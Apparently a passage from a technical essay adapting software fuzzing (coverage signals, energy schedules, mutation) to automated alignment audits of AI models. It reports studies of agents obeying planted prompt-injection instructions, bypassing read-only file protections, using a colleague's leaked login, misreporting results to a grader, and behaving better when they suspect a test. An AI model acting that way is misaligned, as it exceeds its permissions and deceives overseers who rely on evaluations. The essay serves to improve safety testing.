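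A feature can also fail to activate when it should. For *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected texts that activated a feature, had a language model write similar ones, and measured how often the feature activated on the new texts. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters reviewed a sample of the texts that failed to activate a feature and judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, so poor imitations don't explain most of the failures.

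A feature that often fails to activate on relevant text can make a repeated scenario look new. If it activates on a fifth of all conversations in which a target hides a cost from a manager, there is an 80% chance that it won't activate the first time. The search may then credit the auditor with finding a new feature when it activates on a repeat of the same scenario. Using a longer list of features doesn't fix this. Tian and colleagues found that larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, possibly in part because a specific feature such as "algebra" can suppress a general one such as "math". Before measuring sensitivity, they also had to exclude rare features and ones that failed on shortened versions of their own examples, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they had sampled from an autoencoder with about a million.

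Two autoencoders trained on the same model may learn different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With one common design, 2% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the smaller runs reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference did. Good reconstruction, the usual quality check, therefore doesn't guarantee that another autoencoder would produce the same coverage figure.

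Feature coverage is still usable within one campaign, as long as the auditor keeps the same autoencoder throughout. But 80% coverage on a new model can't be compared with 70% on the old one if each figure comes from a separate autoencoder, because the percentages are of different lists of features.

### Novelty or progress toward a failure

Coverage records whether the search has seen a state before, while a directed signal estimates whether a state is closer to a known failure. In the four-byte example, AFL keeps "bood", which is one step closer to "bad!", only because that input takes a new branch. Coverage works there because new states happen to lie on the way to the crash. New activations in a network are not guaranteed to lead toward a failure, since almost any unfamiliar text will produce some new combination of them.

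Evidence from image classifiers favors aiming directly at a failure when testers know which one they want. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an earlier comparison in which a coverage-guided tool was less effective than an attack guided by the network's error. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiments, adding a reward for coverage also made that attack worse. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) reports that directed internal signals have sped up safety testing of language models too.

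Directed signals, by contrast, need examples of the failure, so they are poorly suited to finding misbehavior that nobody has seen. Before July 2026, for example, a developer would have had no obvious reason to build a signal for agents that trade exploits through a package server. Directed signals can also lead a search into dead ends, as in Lehman and Stanley's mazes. An auditor that already has transcripts of deception should probably use a directed signal to look for more of it, and reserve coverage for the part of the search that has no specific target.

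### Choosing a layer and tokens

A middle layer is a reasonable place to start reading activations for feature coverage in an audit, because early layers mostly represent simple properties of the text and the last ones mostly determine the next word. Ghosh and colleagues used layers near the middle of all three of their models. One layer may not be enough, though. Li and colleagues warn that complicated reasoning can depend on circuits spread over several layers, so the analysis is worth repeating at another layer to see whether the same audits still look new.

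The choice of tokens matters at least as much. If the auditor writes about a hospital, hospital features will activate while the target reads the message, whatever it does next. Counting them would reward the auditor for changing the topic, much as counting tool names rewards it for renaming tools. The search should therefore count only activations on tokens that the target writes, including its reasoning and tool calls. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the scenario also affects activations on those tokens.

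The search should take each feature's highest activation, as Li and colleagues do, rather than its average. But a long conversation gives every feature more chances to activate by accident. Suppose each of 16,000 features activates by accident on one token in 100,000, and the target writes 5,000 tokens. About 5% of the features, or roughly 780, will activate by accident at least once in a single audit. If the search counts a feature as covered only after at least three activations, the expected number of features covered by accident falls below one. Accidental activations tend to cluster, so the real improvement would be smaller, but the rule takes little extra work.

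### Counting a feature as new

The autoencoder's list of features needs cleaning before the search begins. The auditor can remove features for punctuation and words such as "According", along with those that don't activate reliably on similar texts. Removing the clearly irrelevant features is better than keeping only those that sound like misbehavior, which would give the list the same limitation as a grid of categories.

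The threshold should depend on the model. Joshi and colleagues found that typical activation levels differ between model families, and they scale their settings by the average nonzero activation in each model. Li and colleagues got better results as they raised their threshold from 1.0 to 2.0, but at 4.0 too few features remained. These numbers apply to their autoencoder, so an auditor would have to test thresholds again on the target model.

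Repeated runs provide a further check, as they do in AFL:

1. Run one scenario five times and record which features each run activates.
2. Count how many features each later run adds to those before it. Suppose the fifth run still adds about 12.
3. When a different scenario comes along, run it and count its new features in the same way.
4. Keep it only if it adds clearly more than 12, and if most of the new features appear again in a second run.

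Without this baseline, the search would count the target's ordinary randomness as exploration, as it would the typos in Ren and colleagues' experiment. The auditor should use the rule only to choose which scenarios to build on. If the judge finds misbehavior, the auditor should save the transcript even if it contains no new feature, just as AFL saves a crash.

Counting features one at a time also misses new combinations. Pei and colleagues illustrate the value of neuron coverage with a network that mistakes a clown for a car, because pictures that activate both the "nose" and "red" neurons are rare. But if the tests already include an ordinary face and a red car, both neurons are covered, and the clown adds no coverage. Similarly, a target that deceives somebody in a hospital may activate only features that earlier audits activated separately.

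Coverage could count pairs of features instead, but 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and new ones would still be turning up after a few thousand audits. Ren and colleagues left out several criteria based on combinations because the computation they require grows too quickly. A shortlist of 50 features forms a manageable 1,225 pairs, but choosing the shortlist again requires some idea of what to look for.

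### Access and cost

Activation coverage can't be measured through an ordinary commercial interface, which returns text and not activations. A developer can read the activations of its own models, and anyone with enough hardware can read those of an open-weight model such as GLM 5.2. Outside auditors of a closed model would need the developer to run the analysis for them or give them access to the model's internals.

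An outsider could instead feed the transcript to an open model and read that model's features. Li and colleagues found some support for moving features between models, as features from a Llama model produced better training data for a Qwen model than Qwen's own features did. But the substitute model only processes what the target wrote. If a lie and an honest mistake produce the same email, the substitute will have the same activations for both. This approach is therefore another way to measure text, and it loses the main advantage of examining the target's own activations.

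An auditor with access to the weights can collect activations with fairly little compute. It can run the target as usual during the conversation, then pass the saved transcript through the model once more, which takes much less time than generating the transcript. A small autoencoder adds little to this. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters, an autoencoder with 16,000 features needs about 38 million multiplications per token, or roughly 1.5% of what the model needs. An autoencoder with a million features needs nearly as many multiplications as the model.

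Training the autoencoder takes more work. Ghosh and colleagues' reference run used 500 million tokens, as many as the target's side of 100,000 audits would contain at 5,000 tokens each. The text can come from any large collection rather than from audits, but a developer may have to retrain the autoencoder for each new model. Smaller runs save money if the auditor only needs a good reconstruction, but they are a poor choice if the coverage report names individual features and others need to reproduce it.

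### Checking that novelty predicts misbehavior

A developer can test feature coverage on existing audits before using it to guide new ones. Suppose the developer has 2,000 transcripts from unguided audits, and the judge and a human reader agree that 40 of them contain misbehavior. The developer goes through the transcripts in random order and counts how many new features each one adds. Early transcripts will always add more, so the developer has to repeat this with many different orders and average each transcript's counts. The developer should also adjust the counts for length, since a target that writes more activates more features.

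The developer then divides the transcripts into a more novel half and a less novel half. If novelty is irrelevant, each half should contain about 20 cases of misbehavior. A split of 28 to 12 or more uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, assuming the 40 cases are independent. Cases from the same seed instruction are not independent, so the developer should count them together or check that no single seed accounts for the whole difference.

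A clear split could still arise only because unusual scenarios cause more misbehavior. To separate the effect of the scenario from that of the behavior, the developer can copy Ren and colleagues' comparison between errors and noise. This requires scenarios in which the target misbehaved in some runs and behaved well in others. If the misbehaving runs add more new features than the good ones, the activations contain information about what the target did. If both add the same number, feature coverage reflects the scenario rather than the behavior, and category labels could probably provide the same guidance without access to the model's weights.

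## Changing scenarios and dividing the audit budget

A coverage signal can identify scenarios worth keeping, but the auditor still has to turn each one into new scenarios and decide how many audits to devote to it. A fuzzer's random edits would turn a scenario into nonsense, and each variant takes minutes to run.

### Changing one part at a time

Suppose the corpus contains the office scenario from the example archive, in which the assistant hid an overspend from a manager. An auditor could vary six parts of it:

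| Part | Stored scenario | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Assistant in a finance office | Assistant to an outside accountant |
| Stakes | The overspend is embarrassing | The overspend could cost a colleague their job |
| Tools | Files and email | Files, email and the company's payment system |
| Oversight | The manager reads every report | Nobody reads the reports until the end of the year |
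| Length | The manager asks for the total at once | The manager asks after 20 turns of ordinary bookkeeping |
| Starting point | The conversation begins from nothing | The conversation resumes just before the target wrote its report |

Changing one part of a scenario at a time shows which parts affect the target's behavior, as in Anthropic's whistleblowing case study. The auditor needs to run each version several times, though, because a target that lies half the time will often tell the truth in a single run by chance.

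Changing one part of a scenario at a time can also miss a failure that needs two conditions. If a target lies only when a colleague's job is at risk and nobody reads the reports, neither change alone will trigger the lie. A scenario with six parts and one alternative for each has six single changes and 15 pairs. Running all 21 versions three times takes 63 audits, which is practical for a few promising scenarios but not for the whole corpus.

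How much a scenario changes also depends on which text the auditor edits. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram and Padhye, 2026) explains that when a fuzzer builds a structured file from a list of random choices, a small mutation to an early choice can restructure the whole file. Seed instructions probably have the same problem. If someone changes "manager" to "nurse" in the seed, the auditor may also invent different tools, files and pressures. Editing the finished system message and tool list is safer. Resuming from a saved turn gives the most control, since everything before that turn stays the same.

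AlphaPetri is a tool that evolves seed instructions for Petri. In a small pilot, 4 of 15 evolved seeds led the open-weight model Kimi K2 to seriously deceive users, compared with 5 of 15 seeds written by people.

### Why rewrites drift back

The easiest way to vary a scenario is to ask a language model to rewrite it, but repeated rewriting produces less variety than one might expect. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models rewrite short programs 300 times, each time starting from the previous version. The programs steered an agent around a grid with commands such as "turn left" and "if there is a wall ahead". The researchers accepted every valid rewrite instead of selecting programs by score.

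In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the rewrites returned to a structure that had already appeared. A typical chain of 300 rewrites therefore produced at most about 20 new structures. The other rewrites mostly swapped details, such as left for right, within a familiar template. The drift varied in strength but persisted across 50 wordings of the instruction and several models. A traditional mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, did not converge nearly as much.

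Ordinary text behaves similarly. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The models soon alternated between two groups of similar wordings, so each version resembled the one from two rounds earlier. Switching randomly among four prompts or alternating between models did not break the cycle. This experiment probably overstates the problem for audits, because a paraphrase has to keep the original meaning and the researchers always continued from the most probable candidate.

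An auditor might drift in the same way by writing a long series of scenarios in which an employee finds a discrepancy and the boss wants it gone before a deadline. The setting changes from an office to a hospital to a bank, but the story stays the same.

In both experiments, the model worked from the latest version without a list of what it had already produced. Showing it that list might help. The auditor can also return to the corpus often instead of building long chains of rewrites. Letting ordinary code choose the change is more dependable. For example, the code could pick "nobody reads the reports until the end of the year" at random from a list of possible changes, and the model would only have to make the scenario consistent with it. Somebody has to write the list, which is also a weakness of a grid of categories, but the model can't steer every variant back to the same story.

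More novelty doesn't always improve results, however. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models improve solutions to eight tasks, including planning short routes and writing better prompts. Across 72,000 candidate solutions, they found no significant link between the novelty of a model's solutions and its final result. The best models made frequent small improvements and gradually narrowed their search around good solutions. Novelty helped only when the search stayed close to good solutions.

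In these tasks, the search could improve a score step by step and needed only one good answer. An auditor needs to find many different failures, and often every scenario it tries scores 1. The result is therefore most relevant once the auditor has found something. If a scenario scores 4 out of 10 for deception, it is worth trying small changes to it. Large changes are better suited to parts of the archive with no signs of trouble.

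### How fuzzers assign energy

The energy of a stored input is the number of variants a fuzzer makes from it, and it determines where most of the fuzzer's effort goes. Böhme and colleagues analyze energy with a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state. Each state is a path through the program, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that mutating an input that follows path i produces one that follows path j.

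In the four-byte example, the input "bill" has the correct first letter. Three-quarters of its variants take the same path, nearly a quarter lose the "b", and one in 1,024 gains the "a" that leads to the next path. If a variant of an input on path i has probability pᵢⱼ of taking path j, a search needs 1/pᵢⱼ variants on average to get from i to j, but this probability is unknown in advance.

Most variants follow a few common paths. When Böhme and colleagues ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the symbols in a compiled program, 30% of the paths received only one input each. Another 10% received between 1,000 and 100,000, often because the program was rejecting invalid files. AFL gives a stored input roughly the same energy every time, so it keeps testing these crowded paths.

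AFLFast changes the energy of an input on path i to

E(i) = min(α(i)/β × 2^s(i) / f(i), M)

where

- s(i) is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen the input
- f(i) is the number of generated inputs that have taken the same path
- α(i) is AFL's own estimate of the input's value, based on factors such as its speed and coverage
- β is a constant that keeps the first attempts small
- M is an upper limit, about 160,000 in AFL

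A new input starts with little energy, which doubles each time the fuzzer returns to it. Dividing this energy by f(i) moves effort from common paths to rare ones. In eight 24-hour runs, AFLFast found three vulnerabilities that AFL missed and found six others about seven times faster. AFLFast uses the same mutations as AFL, so the gain comes from allocating effort better.

Entropic, a later schedule, considers how varied the results of mutating an input have been. Böhme, Manès and Cha (2023), in *Boosting Fuzzer Efficiency*, measure this with entropy. If each variant shows one of S known behaviors, and pᵢ is the chance that it shows behavior i, then

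H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_S log p_S)

An input has low entropy if its variants nearly always do the same thing, as Fraser explains in an introduction to the paper. Entropic chooses each stored input with a probability proportional to its entropy. It estimates the chances from the n variants made so far, Yᵢ of which showed behavior i:

pᵢ = (Yᵢ + 1) / (S + n)

Without the added 1, an input with no variants would have an entropy of zero, and the fuzzer would never choose it. Adding 1 makes all behaviors equally likely at the start, so an untested input gets the highest possible entropy. The full version also ignores very common behaviors, because they made the estimates for different inputs almost identical.

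### Dividing 100 audits

Suppose an auditor has three starting scenarios, A, B and C, and sorts the target's behavior into four classes. In the first runs, the target reported honestly in A, asked for advice in B and left out a figure in C. The auditor then chose each scenario twice and made a total of ten variants of each. In one variant of C, the target changed a record, so the auditor added that variant to the corpus as scenario D. The table shows what happened in the variants and how each formula would divide the next 100 audits.

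| Scenario | Honest report | Asked for advice | Left out a figure | Changed a record | AFLFast | Entropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 23 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 52 | 29 |
| D | – | – | – | – | 26 | 31 |

Across all 30 variants, the target reported honestly 21 times, asked for advice six times, left out a figure twice and changed a record once. If α and β are the same for every scenario and no scenario reaches the limit, AFLFast gives scenario A a weight of 2²/21 = 0.19. B gets 2²/6 = 0.67, C gets 2²/2 = 2, and D, which the auditor hasn't chosen yet, gets 2⁰/1 = 1. The weights add up to 3.86, so C receives 2/3.86, or 52%, of the audits.

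Under Entropic, A's estimated probabilities are 11/14 for an honest report and 1/14 for each of the other three behaviors, which gives an entropy of 0.75 with natural logarithms. The entropies of B, C and D are 1.05, 1.33 and 1.39. D gets the most audits because the auditor knows the least about its variants.

Both schedules neglect A, which is sensible if its variants are all alike. But an even split of 25 audits per scenario would also do well. If one in ten variants of C leads to a changed record, 25 audits have a 93% chance of finding another changed record, compared with 99.6% for 52 audits. Scheduling matters more in a corpus of several hundred scenarios, where an even split would leave many with no audits.

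### Learning from very few runs

The AFLFast shares in the table depend on small counts. If the target had left out a figure in one more variant, C's share would fall from 52 to 42. Scenario A's ten honest reports are also weak evidence. They are compatible with a misbehavior rate of up to 26%, so an auditor that dropped A after ten runs might miss misbehavior there.

Fuzzers rarely have this problem. In an experiment by Böhme, Manès and Cha on 263 programs, Entropic covered more code than the standard schedule in about 77% of the programs after six hours, but it took around ten minutes to catch up with it. All of these programs could process more than 1,000 inputs a second, so ten minutes is at least 600,000 runs. At one audit a minute, 600,000 audits would take more than 13 months.

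That comparison is a little harsh, because the slow start had a second cause. Early in a campaign, nearly every input reveals something new, so it hardly matters which one the fuzzer mutates. The choice matters more later, when discoveries are rare, but an audit campaign of a few hundred runs may end before then.

A detailed coverage signal makes the shortage worse. Suppose the auditor tracks 1,000 behaviors instead of four and again has ten variants of each scenario. The 1 added to each behavior's count now outweighs the data. The entropy is 6.89 for scenario A and 6.91 for an untested scenario, so Entropic would divide the budget almost evenly.

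An auditor should therefore keep its counts coarse, and it can pool them across related scenarios. A hundred audits spread over the 90 cells of the example archive give about one audit per cell, but about 33 for each of the three levels of oversight. If the target behaves worse when nobody checks, the pooled counts may show it long before any single cell does. The limits on energy should also be low. VeriGrey's maximum of three variants per choice is more realistic here than AFL's 160,000.

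One advantage of slow runs is that the auditor can spend much more effort choosing the next one. A fuzzer that runs thousands of inputs a second has time for little more than simple arithmetic between runs, but an auditor can have a model read every transcript and explain why a scenario looks promising, as the reviewer did in Slocum and colleagues' experiment. A transcript in which the target considers changing a record but decides against it is useful, even though it would be counted as just another honest report.

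### Trying these ideas on an agent

Bhatt and colleagues tested several search designs on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They planted malicious instructions in files the agent might read and searched for cases where the agent obeyed them. Their method was based on Go-Explore, an algorithm developed for games. Go-Explore stores the situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there.

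The main report covers 28 runs, most lasting one to three minutes. Each run produced "findings", or alerts from an automatic detector, 70–90% of which were false alarms. A finding counted as a verified attack only if there was also evidence that a planted instruction had caused a dangerous action.

The search needed a rule for deciding when two situations were the same. One version compared only the names of the tools the agent had called, while a more detailed version also compared arguments, outputs and recent user messages. Bhatt and colleagues ran both with five random seeds. (A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices and has nothing to do with a seed instruction.)

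| Random seed | Findings, tool names only | Findings, detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that chance matters more than the choice of algorithm, and describe an eightfold spread between random seeds. The factor of eight is actually the gap between the two versions on seed 42, but the conclusion is sound. The detailed version produced between 0 and 16 findings, depending on the seed. Someone who had run only seed 42 would have concluded that the detailed version was far better, but without that seed both versions average 1.75 findings.

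Most of the other experiments used only seed 42. In one of them, the search gave bonus points for signs of progress toward a real attack. Findings fell from 16 to 1, and the agent's tool calls from 84 to 7. Bhatt and colleagues interpret this as the search collapsing onto a few high-scoring situations. That is a real danger, but the comparison starts from the luckiest run in the table, and a run with one finding would not be unusual even without bonuses. In a separate test with the simpler rule, the bonuses produced 18 findings and no verified attacks. Rosu and Wang's auditors responded similarly to simple rewards.

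The evidence that simple rules beat complex ones is also limited. The version that used only tool names found six verified attacks, while the detailed version found none. But all six came from a single 150-second run with a filter that blocked suspicious prompts, and the detailed runs lasted 90 seconds and had no filter. The five-seed comparison, which measures findings instead of verified attacks, favors neither version.

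Several independent searches found more types of attack than one long search. A single heavily tuned agent found five verified attacks in three minutes, all of the same type. Three simple agents with different strategies, running for a minute each, found only two attacks, but of different types. In a larger test without the filter, about 20 agents found four types of attack, and 100 agents found more attacks but no more types. These runs are also few and noisy. Still, splitting an audit budget among several independent searches has little downside, and it reduces the risk that one unlucky start determines the results of the whole campaign.

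### When the generator is already good

Energy schedules and coverage signals help most when a search must pick a few good variants out of many poor ones. Vikram and Padhye asked whether these techniques still help when an AI agent writes the input generator, a program that builds random but valid test inputs.

Vikram and Padhye gave a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 up to an hour to read the source code of a Java library and write a generator for it. The average cost per generator ranged from $7.54 to $12.84, depending on the feedback the agent received. They then tested each generator for three hours with coverage-guided mutation and for three hours with purely random sampling. They did this for seven libraries, with five repetitions, and ran the same comparison on generators written by people.

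For the human-written generators, coverage guidance increased branches reached by an average of 40%, and the improvement was statistically significant for all seven libraries. For the agent-written generators, the average change ranged from −0.1% to +2.0% across three versions of the agent and was never significant. The agent's generators reached significantly more branches than the human-written ones on four of the seven libraries.

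One library accounts for much of the 40%. The human-written generator for Commons Compress, a compression library, produced random bytes, and guidance improved its coverage by 229%. The average gain for the other six libraries was about 8% or 9%. The agent's generator for Commons Compress wrote valid file headers and compression tables from the start, so it didn't need guidance to produce them.

Auditors plausibly resemble the agent more than the random bytes, because they already write coherent scenarios. If so, this strengthens the lesson from VeriGrey's experiment that improving variants should come before adding a coverage signal.

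But the parallel is weak in places. The coding agent could read the library's source code to see which conditions led to which branches, while an auditor can't read a target's weights to see which situations will make it lie. The agent's generators also averaged 17 to 595 inputs a second. Even the slowest could try about 188,000 inputs in three hours, enough for random sampling to reach many unlikely combinations. An audit of a few hundred runs can't rely on volume, so it has more to gain from avoiding repetition.

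The study still used feedback while the agent was writing a generator. The agent could run short fuzzing sessions, look at the results and revise its code. Two versions of the agent also received a report on which important branches their inputs had missed, and coverage improved over the first draft in 74% of their runs. The later mutation loop didn't need guidance. Similarly, an audit could let a model study the gaps after each wave and rewrite the scenario generator, without scheduling individual mutations.

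Feedback could mislead the agent too. In three of five runs on Closure, a JavaScript compiler, one version of the agent saw that it had missed important branches and tried to make more of its programs compile. It wrote shorter, safer programs, and coverage fell. An auditor might similarly respond to low realism scores by switching to bland office scenarios.

The most worrying result for auditors comes from BCEL, a library that reads compiled Java programs. The agent never discovered the library's own tools for building these files, so its generators assembled them byte by byte and covered 54% less than the human-written one. Coverage guidance didn't significantly improve these generators either. A search may therefore gain nothing from guidance because its generator is already thorough, or because the generator has a blind spot that mutation can't fix. Auditors can't tell which is true without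 a better generator for comparison.

The study does suggest a useful design for audits. The coding agent wrote a program that generated inputs through random choices, rather than inventing each input itself. This avoids the drift that Gurkan and colleagues found when a model rewrites its own output. An auditing agent could write a program that picks the role, stakes, tools and oversight at random, and a language model could fill in the details. Two or three agents that haven't seen each other's work could each write such a program. If one program regularly produces a kind of behavior that the others never reach, the developer has found a blind spot that more runs of the others might never have revealed.

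## Judging findings and keeping scenarios realistic

A wider search produces more transcripts, and something has to decide which ones show misbehavior. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Running a program on a new input is easy, but checking whether the output is right can take as much work as writing the program. Fuzzers mostly avoid the problem by looking for crashes. When a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to access, the operating system stops it, which reveals a bug regardless of what the correct output was.

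A language model doesn't crash when it lies to a manager, so the judge has to work out from the transcript what the target knew, what it told the manager, and whether the difference matters. This judgment is also a matter of degree. If the spring expenses were $48,200, reporting "about $48,000" is harmless and reporting $41,200 is not, but "under $50,000, pending corrections" is open to argument.

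*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) addresses this by splitting the verdict into separate judgments. The paper studies coding agents that go further than the user asked. For each scenario, a judge answers a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the target tried to get around a file's write protection. The judge also notes how flagrant and how consequential the behavior was, and marks close decisions as tough calls. A developer can then set the tough calls aside, which a single score of 5 doesn't allow.

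### Reaching a situation and failing in it

A low score may mean that the target behaved well or that it never had the chance to misbehave. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the target is submitting code when its own login fails, and a colleague's valid login is in a nearby file. The three models they tested used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 audits out of 100. But in some audits, the target never ran a command that would have shown it the login.

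Suppose a target sees the login in 40 of 100 audits and uses it in four. Its rate of misbehavior is 10%, not 4%, because the other 60 audits didn't test whether it would use the login. In the earlier formula, s is 40% and r is 10%.

An audit that fails completely can also look like good behavior by the target. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the auditor wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so no audit took place. The run still received the lowest possible sycophancy score, the same as a perfectly honest target would get.

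An auditor should therefore record whether the target reached the situation separately from what it did there, and count only the audits that reached it toward coverage. Ordinary code can often check whether the target reached it, for instance by searching everything the target read for the colleague's login. The auditor can also use this record to choose its next step. If the target never saw the login, the auditor should put it somewhere more obvious. If the target saw the login but did not use it, the auditor should run the scenario more times or add more pressure.

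### Ten real cases and 100 false alarms

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 audits and the target misbehaves in ten of them (0.1%). Suppose also that the judge flags 95% of the transcripts with misbehavior and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target misbehaved | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Target behaved well | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |

The developer gets about 10 true flags and 100 false ones, so each flag has only a 9% chance of being correct. The judge is fairly accurate, but there are 999 transcripts without a problem for every one with a problem. Perfect sensitivity would add only half a true flag on average, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 90 false ones.

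A person can read 110 transcripts in a few days, but the problem gets worse when a search uses the flags to choose which scenarios to try next. Suppose it makes ten variants of every flagged scenario, or about 1,100 new audits. About 95 of these are variants of real cases. If the target misbehaves in 10% of those, the judge flags about nine more real cases.

The other 1,000 variants come from false alarms, and their effect depends on why the judge made the mistakes. If the mistakes were random, the judge flags 1% of these variants, or ten, and nearly half of the new flags are real. But if something in a scenario misled the judge, such as the user asking the target to play a dishonest character in a story, variants of that scenario will often mislead the judge too. If half of the 1,000 variants do, the judge raises 500 new false alarms, and fewer than 2% of the new flags are real.

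Judges probably make many mistakes of this kind, since a model is likely to misread similar transcripts in similar ways. This may have happened in Bhatt and colleagues' Go-Explore study, where some bonuses produced findings but no verified attacks.

A simple precaution is to keep flagged transcripts out of the corpus, as AFL does with crashes. The auditor would make variants of a flagged transcript only after confirming that the misbehavior is real.

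### From flags to findings

Confirming a flag can take four steps, with the cheapest first:

1. Give the transcript to a second judge from a different model family, and require it to cite the messages that support its verdict.
2. Replay the scenario several times from a turn shortly before the misbehavior.
3. Group the surviving findings by cause.
4. Have a person read at least one transcript from each group, along with the tool log.

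If the second judge has the same error rates as the first but makes unrelated mistakes, the 110 flags in the example shrink to nine real cases and one false alarm. If it repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, 50 false alarms remain. Real judges probably fall between these two cases. Slater and colleagues used three judges from different families and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement about the target's behavior ranged from 0.63 to 0.75, which they call moderate. They had started with Claude Sonnet 5 as the only judge but replaced it because it often refused the task. A refusal should be recorded as a missing verdict, not as a verdict that the target behaved well.

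Screening in stages also works at a much larger scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. A simple scan first checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2% of the total, to answer the harder question of what the model had done. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

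Replaying a scenario measures how often the misbehavior happens, but it can't prove a finding false. A target that misbehaves 10% of the time has a 12% chance of behaving well in 20 consecutive replays. The developer should keep the original transcript even if no replay reproduces the misbehavior, because the target did misbehave in it.

Auditors need to group flags because one cause can produce hundreds of them. In Lim and Neo's locked-file scenario, the target has to change a file, finds that it is read-only, and can either stop or get around the protection. Each of the three models got around it in 87% to 94% of audits, or more than 260 flags in 300 audits. Fuzzers often group crashes by where in the code the program failed, but an audit has no such location to group by.

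These flags could all come from one harmless misunderstanding, in which the target mistakes the error for a broken setting and repairs it. Lim and Neo checked this by rerunning the same audits with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped the flagged behavior completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 audits. In one, it called the rule a hard constraint and then tried to work around it. Adding the rule therefore separated a common misunderstanding from a rarer and more worrying failure. Chen and colleagues apply the same principle when they test whether one rule prevents two failures, but the failures that persist despite the rule may be more important.

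People make mistakes in the last step too. Lim and Neo had an annotator label 30 audits without seeing the judges' verdicts. The annotator agreed with two of the three judges in all 18 cases where the transcript was clear enough to decide. The third judge checked for file edits when the user had only asked a question, and the annotator agreed with it in seven of ten cases. In the other three, the target had edited only comments or documentation. The annotator didn't count these edits, although the written rules counted any edit.

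A reviewer who reads too quickly can also dismiss a real finding. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) skimmed runs in which a grader had accused Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. The model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Reviewers therefore need to see the code and the tool log as well as the target's account of them.

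### When the target suspects a test

A developer may learn little about real use from a confirmed finding if the scenario was absurd. A search that rewards novelty tends to move toward absurd scenarios because ordinary ones run out first. After trying an office, a hospital and a bank, it might put the bookkeeping assistant on an oil rig during a mutiny. This scenario scores high on novelty because no earlier audit resembles it, but hardly any user would create it, and the target may guess that it is a test.

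Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. In one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. This figure comes from a single test and doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

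Anthropic's own audits give a figure closer to what an auditor needs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators with interpretability tools reviewed audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, they linked the model's internal recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. The share was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this recognition changed the model's behavior.

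Telling a model that it is in a benchmark can greatly reduce how often it cheats. peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice ran this on a single task over a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

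Suspicion doesn't always improve behavior, though. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test and telling it an incorrect one moved its results substantially in opposite directions. The line that peralice added also gave a purpose, which may be part of why it worked.

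A coverage count that ignores suspicion can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose a cell in the example archive holds 29 clean audits. If the target acts as it would in real use, these audits have a 95% chance of catching a behavior that appears in 10% of runs. If the target suspects a test in 43% of audits and always behaves well when it does, the chance falls to 82%. If it suspects a test in 96% of audits, the chance is only 11%, although the cell still shows 29 audits. The assumption that suspicion always prevents misbehavior is extreme, but we can't tell from the archive how far it holds.

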